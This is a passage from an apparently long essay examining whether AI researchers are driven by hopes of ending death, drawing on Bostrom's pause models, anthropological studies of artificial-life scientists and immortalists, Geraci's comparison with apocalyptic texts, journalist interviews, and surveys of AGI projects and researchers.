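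People who fear both dying and AI therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing directly, or the narrow medical tools that Aguirre recommends. Success would lengthen their lives and reduce what they lose by waiting for AGI. In Bostrom's models, however, even if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before AGI arrived, the best pause would not be dramatically longer at his usual discount rate, because impatient people would still want the better life they expect AGI to bring.

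Nobody knows whether such treatments will come in time. Life Biosciences treated its first patient with cell reprogramming only in June 2026, for an eye disease. Supporters of faster AI development can reasonably argue that ageing research has been disappointing for decades and that only a much more intelligent researcher will change that. But this is a claim about biology, and calling delay murder does not help show whether it is true.

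### "Sidepromising"

Some computer scientists think that their colleagues use promised benefits to avoid questions about harm. In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) use the word "sidepromising" for developing a harmful technology while stressing its hypothetical benefits and playing down or ignoring the harm. They teach at Colorado College and wrote the paper, which they call a work in progress, for an engineering education conference.

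Their best evidence comes from robotics. Over the past twenty years, the phrase "search and rescue" has appeared in 155 papers at one leading robotics conference and in about 192 at another. Some of these papers mention it only in passing, and a few describe robots that could carry an injured person. But many deal only with searching, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also be used to find somebody to shoot. One set of training images for rescue drones includes people running or apparently hiding under cars.

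They make the same accusation against researchers who say that AI will cure cancer, but give no similar count. But they have a good point about access. An American patient who can get a new AI tool only through an insurer may be no better off, even if the tool makes the health system more efficient and more profitable.

Jackson and Scott attribute promises of rescue or cures to the pressures on researchers, who need money from armies and companies and also approval from colleagues who want science to do good. Such promises help win that approval. Jackson and Scott do not accuse researchers of lying, but think many deceive themselves.

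They want journals to tell reviewers not to take such promises at face value. Authors who predicted a benefit might have to supply evidence of it within, say, eight years. Otherwise the publisher would delete the claim or add a sentence saying it had not come true. This would discourage careless promises, but eight years is short for medicine, where even the first CRISPR treatment took eleven.

The term "sidepromising" fits some AI leaders better than others. Altman came close to it in September 2025, when he gave a possible cure for cancer as a reason to build huge data centres. Amodei makes bolder medical promises, but he has also published a long essay about AI's dangers, so it would be unfair to say he ignores them. A critic also has to show that a technology is harmful before accusing anyone of sidepromising, and people arguing about AI usually disagree about whether it is.

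### What the public wants

Many people like the idea of medical AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, about two-thirds of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines. Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed AI researchers and their opponents, told Qureshi that advances in health and science are among the most popular outcomes of AI in polling by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research. Whatever else Amodei hopes for, curing "most diseases" is a sensible promise to make to a general audience.

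Much longer lives are less popular. In 2013 Pew asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, though about two-thirds thought that most other people would want the treatments. When asked how long they would like to live, respondents gave a median answer of 90 years.

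Those answers may depend on what people imagine old age to be like. In a 2015 survey, a large majority chose to live to 120 or longer if they were promised lasting physical and mental health. People can also change their minds as death gets closer. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The relatives and others who spoke for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

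He uses that study to argue against the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70, after which more years add little. But he acknowledges that people who hold this view should favour a much later launch. The public's answers to Pew can also be put into his simple model. If people want to live to 90 and see no value in anything beyond that, success with AI gives the typical 30-year-old at most 60 worthwhile years instead of 1,400. That is only 20 more than they would have without AI. The threshold then falls from 97 per cent to 33 per cent, or lower if AI can't guarantee that everyone reaches 90.

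Sun thinks people in the AI industry miss this difference because they mostly talk to each other. They describe a future of endless leisure and life, but describing it more eloquently won't help if, as she says, their audience mostly wants to work and often doesn't want to live forever.

### "Where is the cancer cure?"

Even the popular promise of cures becomes less convincing with repetition. Sun told Qureshi that when people in AI say their technology might cure cancer, she constantly hears the reply, "Where is the cancer cure?" She thinks company leaders who keep promising to end all disease eventually lose credibility. Amodei seemed to agree in August 2026, when he called the claim about cancer a cliché, but three months later he was promising investors an end to the disease.

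The complaint is a little unfair to the original forecasts. The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast start when powerful AI arrives, and a drug designed last year would normally still be years from approval. But leaders often leave out these caveats when they speak in public, and listeners can't be expected to know them.

The companies that promise cures also warn that AI could threaten jobs and even human survival. As Sun describes it, the public weighs help with writing emails against losing a job or being killed, and thinks this a poor trade. Cures are supposed to make it a better one. But the risks and the data centres are arriving now, while the cures are still forecasts, so people have to trust the companies to deliver the benefits they want.

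Sun doubts that advertising can fix this. She thinks opinion would improve if people saw medical breakthroughs that clearly came from AI and could get the treatments at an affordable price.

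## What have anthropologists and other observers found among AI researchers?

The public mostly hears about the aims of AI from company leaders and writers of popular books. A few scholars have instead studied people who work in AI or related fields, and the journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading laboratories. Their subjects range from biologists who simulate evolution to people who plan to have themselves frozen, so the findings are hard to combine.

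### Artificial life in Santa Fe

In the early 1990s Stefan Helmreich, then a doctoral student in anthropology at Stanford, did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute, a small research centre in New Mexico. He studied scientists in artificial life, a field in which people write programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, and then watch what evolves. He interviewed the scientists, observed them at work and examined a few of their simulations closely. His dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), reports their claim that life is a property of how matter is organised, which would mean that something can be alive without being made of cells. Some of them believed that their programs were alive.

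That claim resembles Moravec's view that a person is a pattern that could exist in a machine as well as in a brain. But a scientist can believe that a program is alive without hoping to become a program.

Helmreich's *Silicon Second Nature* (2000) describes an institute with about forty scientists at any one time, about 90 per cent of them men by his repeated counts. The institute treated him as one of its graduate fellows. As a long-haired white man in his mid-twenties, he fitted in so easily that some people never realised he was an anthropologist, which probably made them less guarded.

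Helmreich devoted one chapter to religion. According to the Times Higher Education review *Scientists who need to get ALife* (1999), the chapter explains how artificial life could take the place of a religion for certain researchers. Some told him that the field had given them a somewhat spiritual sense of the world. Publishers Weekly's review, *Silicon Second Nature*, adds that some of these people were atheists, and that others saw themselves as the vanguard of evolution, colonising new realms with their digital offspring.

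Helmreich sometimes read too much into the scientists' choice of words. They called Chris Langton, the field's founder, its "guru", which Helmreich took as a sign of religion, but programmers use that word for any expert who helps others. He also found masculine and biblical imagery in the word "seed", which programmers use for the number that starts a random sequence. His interviews about spiritual experience are better evidence, though they come from one small institute in a field related to AI but separate from it.

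### Cryonicists and immortalists

The anthropologist Abou Farman's book *On Not Dying* (2020) is an ethnography of American immortalists, people who already hoped to live indefinitely by technical means. Many of them had signed up for cryonics. In a later encyclopedia article, *Transhumanism* (2022), Farman explains that the wider movement came to gather around cryonics because it combined the prospect of defeating death with something people could do. Cryonics attracted biologists, physicists, space enthusiasts, science-fiction readers and, "crucially, computer scientists".

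Ideas about computers entered the movement very early. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded cryonics, began thinking about death and the power of science while in hospital with wounds from the Second World War. His book *The Prospect of Immortality* was published commercially in the mid-1960s, at about the time of Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines. Ettinger drew on cybernetics, a post-war theory that described animals and machines in the same terms. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating, and on this theory an animal's behaviour is a more elaborate version of the same loop. More than twenty years before *Mind Children*, Ettinger suggested that if a mind is also a way of processing information, it might continue in a machine after the body dies.

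Farman thinks these hopes grew out of secular thought. Someone who does not believe in a soul, an afterlife or a cosmic purpose has to accept that death is final and that the universe is indifferent to it. In Farman's account, immortalists respond to both problems by treating the self as information, which could outlast the body, and intelligence as something the universe itself is developing. Julian Huxley, the atheist biologist whose 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name, opened that essay by saying the universe was becoming conscious of itself, and half a century later Kurzweil wrote of the universe "waking up".

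Farman's work shows that some computer scientists took part in the movement. It can't show how many AI researchers share its hopes, because people who pay to be frozen already want to live longer. The immortalists also disagree about how secular they are. In *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein studied transhumanists in Russia who practise cryonics and plan to build robotic bodies for transferred minds. They argued with the Orthodox Church, and with one another about religion.

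### The religion of technology

Other scholars have traced the same hopes to Christianity. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors had for centuries seen their work as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. He extended the argument to AI. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* lists George Boole, Claude Shannon, Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec among the people he discussed, and describes a hope that disembodied intelligence would be a step towards personal immortality.

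Some AI researchers have expressed that hope. The computer designer Danny Hillis, who is also on the list, said that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". But the list also includes people whose work had other obvious sources. Boole wanted to put logic into algebra, and Shannon worked on telephone circuits and secret codes. When Turing considered religious objections to thinking machines in 1950, he wrote that he was "not very impressed with theological arguments". Noble worked from books and papers, and a historian who searches several centuries of them for religious remarks will find plenty. Those remarks show that the idea kept coming back, but they don't establish that it drove the research.

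### Geraci's comparison, feature by feature

Robert Geraci recalled in a 2026 Hunger for Wholeness interview, *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, that he had planned a dissertation on religion, science and art, and chose robotics as his science because he thought robots were cool. He then found that roboticists were discussing immortality and the resurrection of the dead. He said their books were "the most religious things I had read", even though he was then doing a doctorate in religious studies.

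Geraci compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient apocalypses, Jewish and Christian texts in which God reveals how the present world will end. His examples include the Book of Revelation and two Jewish works, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, both written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) summarise the comparison in four features: a universe divided in two, a feeling of alienation, a glorious new world, and people who have left their mortal condition behind. They also add a future divided into two stages. Geraci's 2010 article also covers resurrection and inevitability.

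| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer in a corrupt world | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| A new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A universe of thinking machines, much of it virtual |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds, first in robots and later in virtual bodies |
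| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Computers simulate the dead in enough detail to bring them back |
| Inevitability | God has fixed the outcome, and it is near | Evolution and faster computers guarantee it within decades |
| Two stages | Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem | Robots turn Earth into a paradise before machines replace biological life |

Moravec wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst aspect of a person's death. Someone who sees death mainly as lost information will think of the body as unreliable storage and want to move the information somewhere safer.

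Some rows are better evidence than others. People have wanted to avoid death nearly everywhere, and Chinese emperors took elixirs to prevent it without any influence from Revelation. Far fewer people have predicted that a temporary paradise on Earth would come before a final transformation, or that the dead would return, so those parallels are harder to explain by a general fear of dying.

The table also leaves out God's judgment of the dead and punishment of the wicked, which make up a large part of Revelation. Moravec and Kurzweil describe no judge and hardly any wicked people. Thelot treats money as a substitute for judgment, since only people who can afford the technology would be saved. That is a reasonable worry about inequality, but being unable to afford the technology is not a judgment on how someone lived. The writers Geraci groups together also disagree with one another. The engineer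 Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

In his 2010 article, Geraci wrote that almost all the authors reject the God of the Bible but use themes of salvation to give their books authority. In the 2026 interview he still thought that they had done this on purpose. Kurzweil called his project a "spiritual quest" and has spoken to Unitarian Universalist congregations, and Moravec filled his 1999 book *Robot* with biblical allusions.

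Geraci never got to ask Moravec about this. He wrote to him during a summer in Pittsburgh, but Moravec, who had left Carnegie Mellon for a company that makes warehouse robots, replied that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. A colleague advised Geraci to turn up at Moravec's workplace at 11 p.m., because Moravec was always there and would talk at length once he started, but Geraci thought this would be rude. His account of Moravec therefore relies on the books. When Moravec explained himself to other interviewers, he talked about science fiction.

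### What Geraci found among roboticists

Geraci spent that summer, in the late 2000s, at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had done most of his work. Many people there told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, though one would expect hopes of uploading to guide robotics there if they did anywhere. Many of the older staff knew Moravec and had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction.

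Geraci called it odd that the apocalyptic imagination had such a low profile while "permeating many robotics communities". A simpler explanation is that it had little influence on this community. He conceded that faith in uploading has little to do with building a firefighting robot or a six-legged robot for schools. People may also have kept quiet out of embarrassment, and he doesn't say how many he spoke to. Still, these conversations are the most direct evidence anyone collected about working roboticists in those years, and they suggest that the famous books had little effect on daily work.

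He also ran a survey, which the website robots.net and others promoted. Of the robotics enthusiasts who responded, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he calls Apocalyptic AI, most often one by Moravec or Kurzweil. The article does not give the number of respondents. They volunteered after seeing the survey advertised, so people interested in its subject were probably more likely to take part. Many claimed to know a lot about robotics, but the survey covered hobbyists, not professional AI researchers.

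Even a perfect sample would have shown only whether people had read the books. Some readers were presumably curious or wanted something to argue with, and others may have picked up a book years after building their first robot. Shane Legg read Kurzweil in 2001 and took from it a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, which is different from a wish to live for ever. To learn about motives, Geraci would have had to ask when people read the book, whether they believed it, and what they would have done without it. About 70 per cent of the enthusiasts had taken up robots without reading any of these books.

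He thought that belief was more common in AI than in robotics. His evidence includes a complaint by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who compared the number of singularity books in computer science departments to that of pictures of the Rapture in an evangelical bookshop. Lanier was joking to attack these ideas and had not counted anything.

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine that goes to more than 385,000 engineers and other professionals, published a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors agreed with Kurzweil that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but almost all of them thought it would take centuries, which looks very cautious in 2026. Most of the essays opposed the idea of a singularity. Geraci rightly argued that the editors must have considered the idea worth debating, but magazines also devote special issues to ideas that their readers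 find annoying.

Kurzweil's Singularity University is better evidence that some people acted on an interest in these ideas. It opened in 2009 on a NASA campus with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for 40 places on its first graduate programme. But its courses also covered energy, finance and entrepreneurship, so people could have applied for the contacts without expecting to have their minds uploaded to a computer.

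### Robots in Japan

If religion shapes what people hope for from machines, people from different religious traditions should have different hopes. Geraci tested this by looking at Japan.

In Shinto, an old Japanese tradition, a sacred power called kami can be present in trees, rocks, people and manufactured things. Many Japanese people say they have no religion, but Geraci argues that such ideas still affect how they respond to robots. When factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites and workers offered flowers. In 1928, for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton that looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some visitors prayed to it. Minoru Asada, a professor of engineering at Osaka University, has said that Japanese people see a soul in everything, so a machine can be a friend or partner.

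Moravec's vision follows the pattern of an apocalypse, in which the world is corrupt and the faithful leave it for a better one. But if sacred power is already present in ordinary things, a robot can join the world as it is, and people don't have to give up their bodies to live alongside it.

The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Japan has an ageing population and a shortage of workers, and its children grew up with comics about friendly robots. Geraci also took most of his examples from other people's books about Japanese robotics, and some are weaker evidence than they seem. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, but he attributed it to everything else as well, and he has said that no one can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci called for much more research on Japan and said that nobody knew how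 the religions of India might affect robotics. He later did research at two institutes in Bangalore and wrote books about Indian science and AI.

### Does the likeness prove anything?

A parallel between two stories doesn't prove that one came from the other, but Geraci can point to some ways the older story could have influenced the newer one, such as through Moravec's biblical allusions. In the 2026 interview, he added that the ideas took shape in the United States during the Cold War, when people feared that the world could end at any moment and also thought that science could do almost anything. Christian ideas were so common in American life that, he believes, even atheists absorbed them.

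Farman's secular explanation also accounts for much of this, because people who expect no afterlife have a good reason to want a longer life. Race and empire may also have played a part. In the essay that ended Geraci and Robinson's symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci had missed the history of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson praised the essay as a powerful criticism. Helmreich had already connected artificial life with the American frontier as well as with the Bible. A forecast that minds will settle the galaxy sounds at least as much like a story about settlers as like Revelation.

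Ilia Delio, the theologian who interviewed Geraci for Hunger for Wholeness, suggested that every human mind may long for immortality and bliss. If she is right, engineers could have developed these longings without borrowing them from anyone. These explanations can all be partly true, and it would be impossible to tell from the books alone how much each contributed.

Even a proven religious origin would not make the forecasts false. People told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane. In his 2010 article, Geraci mostly avoids the mistake of judging the forecasts by their origin, arguing that the promises matter to public debate whether or not they are plausible. But around 2018, in an essay for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, he wrote that the religious parallels cast doubt on immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has ever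 come true.

That argument depends on which predictions one compares. Moravec's forecast can be grouped with religious prophecies, which have a long record of failure, or, as an estimate of computing power, with other technical forecasts, some of which have been good. Geraci saw this difficulty and granted that technical progress, unlike a vision, can be measured. He also wrote that Moravec's future looked little closer in 2018 than it had in the 1980s. AI systems now prove famous theorems, but nobody has been uploaded. One part of the forecast has therefore done much better than the other, a difference one could not have predicted from a general judgment about apocalyptic visions.

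Thelot makes a similar argument about warnings that AI is dangerous. He divides apocalyptic stories into six steps: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a perfect age. Warnings about AI fit all six, with job losses as the trials and the researchers who make AI safe as the rescuers. He concludes that the warnings should have less influence on policy and are more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. But a Cold War warning about nuclear weapons could have followed the same steps, and the missiles were real, so people have to examine the AI itself to find out whether a warning is sound.

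Geraci's recent doubts are of this more useful kind. In the 2026 interview he said that he was "on the fence" about superintelligence and found it easier to believe in than superabundance, the idea that machines will make everyone rich. Moravec had expected everybody to own shares in the robot companies, but Geraci asked why anyone who invented such a robot would hand over the shares. His objection is about how rich people behave and doesn't depend on any resemblance between AI predictions and apocalyptic writing.

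### Interviews at the AI laboratories

Unlike these scholars, Sun studied the companies now trying to build AGI, through off-the-record conversations she described to 80,000 Hours in 2026. She asked researchers at the leading laboratories how they thought AI would affect the world and how optimistic they were. Almost all expected many people to lose their jobs within a few years, and she said it was not uncommon for a researcher to put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 10 per cent. She then asked why they were building it, and whether doing so felt dissonant.

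Sun thought it was "probably more common" for researchers to answer that the risks were worth taking for the world that might follow. In that world, AI would have ended all disease and people would be immortal. Goods would be very cheap, and people could live on a basic income and spend their time with friends and family instead of working at jobs they disliked. She thought many of these researchers found this vision genuinely inspiring.

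Because the answer combined several benefits, it is hard to tell how much the end of death mattered to the people who gave it. A researcher who mainly wanted an end to dull work would have said much the same thing. Sun's question also invited people to defend themselves. They had just said that their work might do terrible harm, so they needed a very large benefit to justify it. They may well have believed what they said, but that benefit may not have been why they took the job.

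Others said that AGI was inevitable, or wanted a financial stake in it. A worried employee of Anthropic could reason that if the company dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. Sun also had some evidence that fear of missing out affects careers. A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to take jobs at AI laboratories, and had chosen dissertation topics to suit. Geraci said in 2026 that too many people with good values would drop them for a job at $400,000 a year.

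In casual conversation, Sun heard a few influential figures in AI favor machines over humans. At one conference, a man complained that everyone was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, while he was more worried that people would stay in charge: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Another told her on a walk that he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun called such views "successionist-lite" and stressed that they were much less common than the other views she heard.

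This is journalism, and she has not said how many researchers she interviewed or how she chose them. *Notes on AI, labor, and China*, a post in her newsletter jasmi.news, mentions more than fifty interviews for a related *New York Times* essay, but that figure includes economists and policy experts. Her ranking of the answers is an informed impression from someone who lives among AI researchers.

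The researchers Sun questioned brought up immortality readily, while many of Geraci's roboticists had never discussed it. The ideas may have spread in the years between, as AI improved and the forecasts began to look less absurd. But the two groups also do different work, and someone who trains a general-purpose model has more reason to think about ending disease than someone trying to improve a robot's balance. Sun's question also invited grander answers than a conversation about Moravec's books did.

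Sun also visited China in the spring of 2026 and met teams from nearly every important AI and robotics laboratory there. The researchers defined AGI as their own replacement and spoke eagerly of building it, and robotics companies cheerfully explained that their machines would do the work of people. Sun found a sense, as in Silicon Valley, that technology moves in one direction and that people had better keep up. She attributed this to fierce competition for jobs and a government that backs AI and represses protest. Geraci traces the belief in inevitable progress to the Bible, but on Sun's account a hard job market can lead people to it.

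## How common are these aims among AI researchers at large?

No large survey of AI researchers seems to have asked whether they hope to end ageing or death, and neither Sun's interviews nor Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts gives the share who do. The closest substitutes are two counts of the stated goals of AGI projects and a small survey of people who study AI in games.

### What AGI projects said they were for

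The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, carried out both counts of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) looked for every project in the world trying to build AGI and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search and found 72. Both surveys used websites, papers, news stories and other published material.

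They sorted each project's stated goals into six categories, and a project could fall into several. A project was humanitarian if its team wanted AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, for instance by solving problems such as poverty and disease, and intellectualist if its team wanted knowledge or wanted to build AGI for the achievement itself. The other categories were profit, benefit to natural ecosystems, animal welfare and transhumanism, which meant building AGI to benefit "advanced biological and/or mechanical beings", possibly including the AGI.

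Only explicit statements from the project or its team members, preferably the leaders, counted. A company that obviously meant to sell its AGI was not classified under "profit" unless somebody there had said that making money was a goal.

| Stated goal | 2017: the 45 projects found at the time | 2017: all 70 projects known by 2020 | 2020: 72 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
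| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| No goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

The field's apparent turn from knowledge to human benefit between the 2017 list of 45 projects and the 2020 list came mostly from better searching. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and her co-authors also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 25 more projects that had already existed in 2017. With these added, humanitarian goals were already ahead of intellectualist ones in 2017, by 33 to 28. By 2020, the humanitarian total had risen by only five and the intellectualist total had fallen by two.

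Even this small change probably has more to do with where projects are based than with what researchers hope for. Between 2017 and 2020 the number of projects at private companies rose from 32 to 39, while the number at universities fell from 21 to 15. In 2020, 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian goals, while 12 of the 15 academic ones stated intellectualist goals. A founder looking for customers has more reason to talk about helping humanity than a professor applying for a grant.

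The five transhumanist projects make up about 7 per cent of the 72, or 9 per cent of the 54 that stated any goal. This is the closest thing to a measurement of transhumanism among people building AGI, but it is a poor one. The definition covers both people who want to enhance humans and people who want machines to succeed them, so Kurzweil and Sutton could fall into the same category. Hopes of curing disease count as humanitarian. Neither longer life for ordinary humans nor the end of suffering has its own category, although two of the three projects under animal welfare said they wanted to benefit sentient beings in general.

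The rule about explicit statements also produces odd results. Ben Goertzel, who has been open about his transhumanism for decades, led two of the 72 projects, SingularityNET and OpenCog, but only SingularityNET is among the five counted as transhumanist. Another of the five, Sigma, is a university project with American military funding.

The figures for profit show how much this method can miss. Only three of the 45 corporate projects said they wanted to make money, and another three said they did not. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that many more were seeking profit. If companies so rarely state a goal that everyone expects of them, some of their founders could easily hope to live forever without the companies saying so publicly.

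The survey also counts each project once, whatever its size. Some were one person's hobby, while the largest had more than a hundred full-time staff. The survey classed four projects as large, namely DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, and none of the five transhumanist projects was among them.

Both surveys are out of date. Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek all started after the second one, which found no AGI project at Amazon or Alibaba in 2020. Amazon has since set up an AGI division, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main goal. The surveys also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless building AGI was a stated goal. There were too many such projects to examine individually, and it was unclear whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Deep learning is now the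 main approach of every leading AGI company. A new count would therefore need different rules for which projects to include, and it would have to give a company with thousands of employees more weight than a hobbyist on GitHub.

### Asking researchers why they do it

Asking researchers about their motives is more direct than counting their public statements. For *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) surveyed 114 authors of papers about AI in games from two 2021 conferences and received 27 replies.

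He first asked respondents an open question about why they had written a recent paper, so that his own list of motives would not influence their answers. About half mentioned a personal interest in the topic, and some were studying games they had played for decades. Of the 25 people who answered that question, five wanted to get their work to the games industry and four wanted it put to practical use. He then asked them to rate how much various factors motivated them, from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, at 4.7, and commercialisation had the lowest, at 1.93 overall and 1.5 among people under 30.

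None of the answers that Cook describes concerns disease, ageing or minds greater than human ones. This is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because someone who writes programs to design Super Mario levels has no obvious reason to think about death at work. The sample is also tiny, and Cook calls his numbers anecdotal. If 5 per cent of game-AI researchers were motivated by a hope of immortality, a random sample of 27 would contain none of them about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Money may have scored low partly because respondents were embarrassed to name it, since earlier research found that many scientists did not want to talk about being motivated by money.

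Cook's reading of the papers is more useful here. He searched every AI paper from one of the two conferences for the reasons authors gave for their work. Many wrote about saving game developers time and money. None mentioned being personally interested in the subject, though this was the strongest motive in his survey. Cook admits he did the same as a doctoral student. He justified a program that invents games by saying, without evidence, that it could lighten developers' workload, and left out that he simply found the problem interesting.

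Anyone who inferred these researchers' motives from their papers would therefore have ranked the motives in almost the reverse order. This is a serious problem for the counts of AGI projects, which relied entirely on published statements.

### The University College London survey

The largest of these surveys included no question about why people work on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses that a team at University College London collected in the summer of 2024. The team extracted the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted in an online archive since January 2020 under four headings related to AI, then emailed 99,516 of those authors, chosen at random.

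Of the people invited, 7.6 per cent started the questionnaire, which is the stated response rate, and about 5.3 per cent finished it. The team analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, or 4.3 per cent of those invited.

A random sample of 4,260 would have a margin of error of about one and a half percentage points. But because so few of the people contacted replied, who chose to answer matters much more. Suppose that 10 per cent of AI researchers hope to end ageing, and that they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about the future of AI. They would then make up 18 per cent of the replies, however many people the team had emailed. They could also be underrepresented, if they are too busy building AI to answer surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer questions like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

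The respondents were much more positive about AI than the British public. Eighty-seven per cent thought its benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Nine per cent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the public. The gap was widest on whether AI could improve people's lives at all. Fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers said it could not, compared with 36 per cent of the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in at least 92 countries, but those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

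When the team asked how AI might improve people's lives, researchers were enthusiastic about education and work. Anyone might expect these benefits from a useful technology, so this optimism isn't a sign of grand hopes. Researchers were also much more in favor of government funding for AI in healthcare and education than for military AI, but wanting public money for AI that reads medical scans doesn't imply expecting an end to disease.

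### What they thought about AGI and its dangers

In the survey, 51 per cent of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The questionnaire did not define AGI, so they may have had very different machines in mind. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, describes "a sense of technological inevitability" in AI research, which is a strong phrase for a view that only about half of them held. Researchers who expected AGI would have agreed whether they dreaded it or looked forward to it.

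Asking how fast AI should be developed tells us a little more about what people want. According to Tech Brew (2025), 29 per cent of respondents thought AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40 per cent thought it shouldn't. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed. But the answers don't reliably show what people hope for either, since Yudkowsky wants to abolish death and still campaigns for a halt.

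The most widely quoted result comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 per cent named existential risk. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) or the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

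The answers support a weaker conclusion, because each person could name only one main worry. The team also counted several related fears separately, including whether people can control AI (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent) and the disempowerment of humans (1 per cent). Together with existential risk, these add up to at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall under several categories. That is still a minority, but much more than the 3 per cent for existential risk alone.

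In 2023 the research group AI Impacts instead asked AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of them put it at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI association, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the risk for granted. The survey's result is compatible with the earlier one, because a researcher can put the risk at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

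Survey answers about hopes would be just as sensitive to wording. If researchers were asked for the probability that AI will end ageing this century, many would give a figure well above zero, and journalists would report that they expect immortality. If they were asked an open question about the best thing AI could do, hardly any might mention ending ageing.

In the London survey, one per cent of respondents said their main worry was that progress in AI might stall or pause. People who are counting on AI to arrive before they die might be expected to worry about that, unless they feel sure that progress will continue.

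### Members of the main AI association

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, asked its community more directly about the goal of AI research. Its survey (AAAI, 2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent were mainly academics and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Given a choice of priorities, 23 per cent put the direct pursuit of AGI first, and 77 per cent preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

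The two options overlapped, so the 77 per cent who chose an acceptable balance of risks and benefits were not necessarily voting against AGI. Amodei, whose company is trying to build AGI, would surely say he wants that balance, and so would a cancer researcher with no interest in AGI. Most of the 77 per cent were not hostile to AGI research either, since The Decoder reports that 70 per cent of all respondents opposed pausing it.

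The 23 per cent figure may not represent the whole membership. People could skip whole topics. For example, only 31 per cent of respondents answered the questions about robots and other AI with a physical body. Those who answered the AGI questions were presumably more interested in AGI than those who didn't. A person could also put AGI first out of curiosity, for a medical reason or to win a race with China.

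Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the AI research community should stop treating AGI as its guiding aim, because the concept is so contested that it gets in the way of choosing good goals. A researcher could accept this argument and still want AI to cure every disease.

### The people these surveys mostly missed

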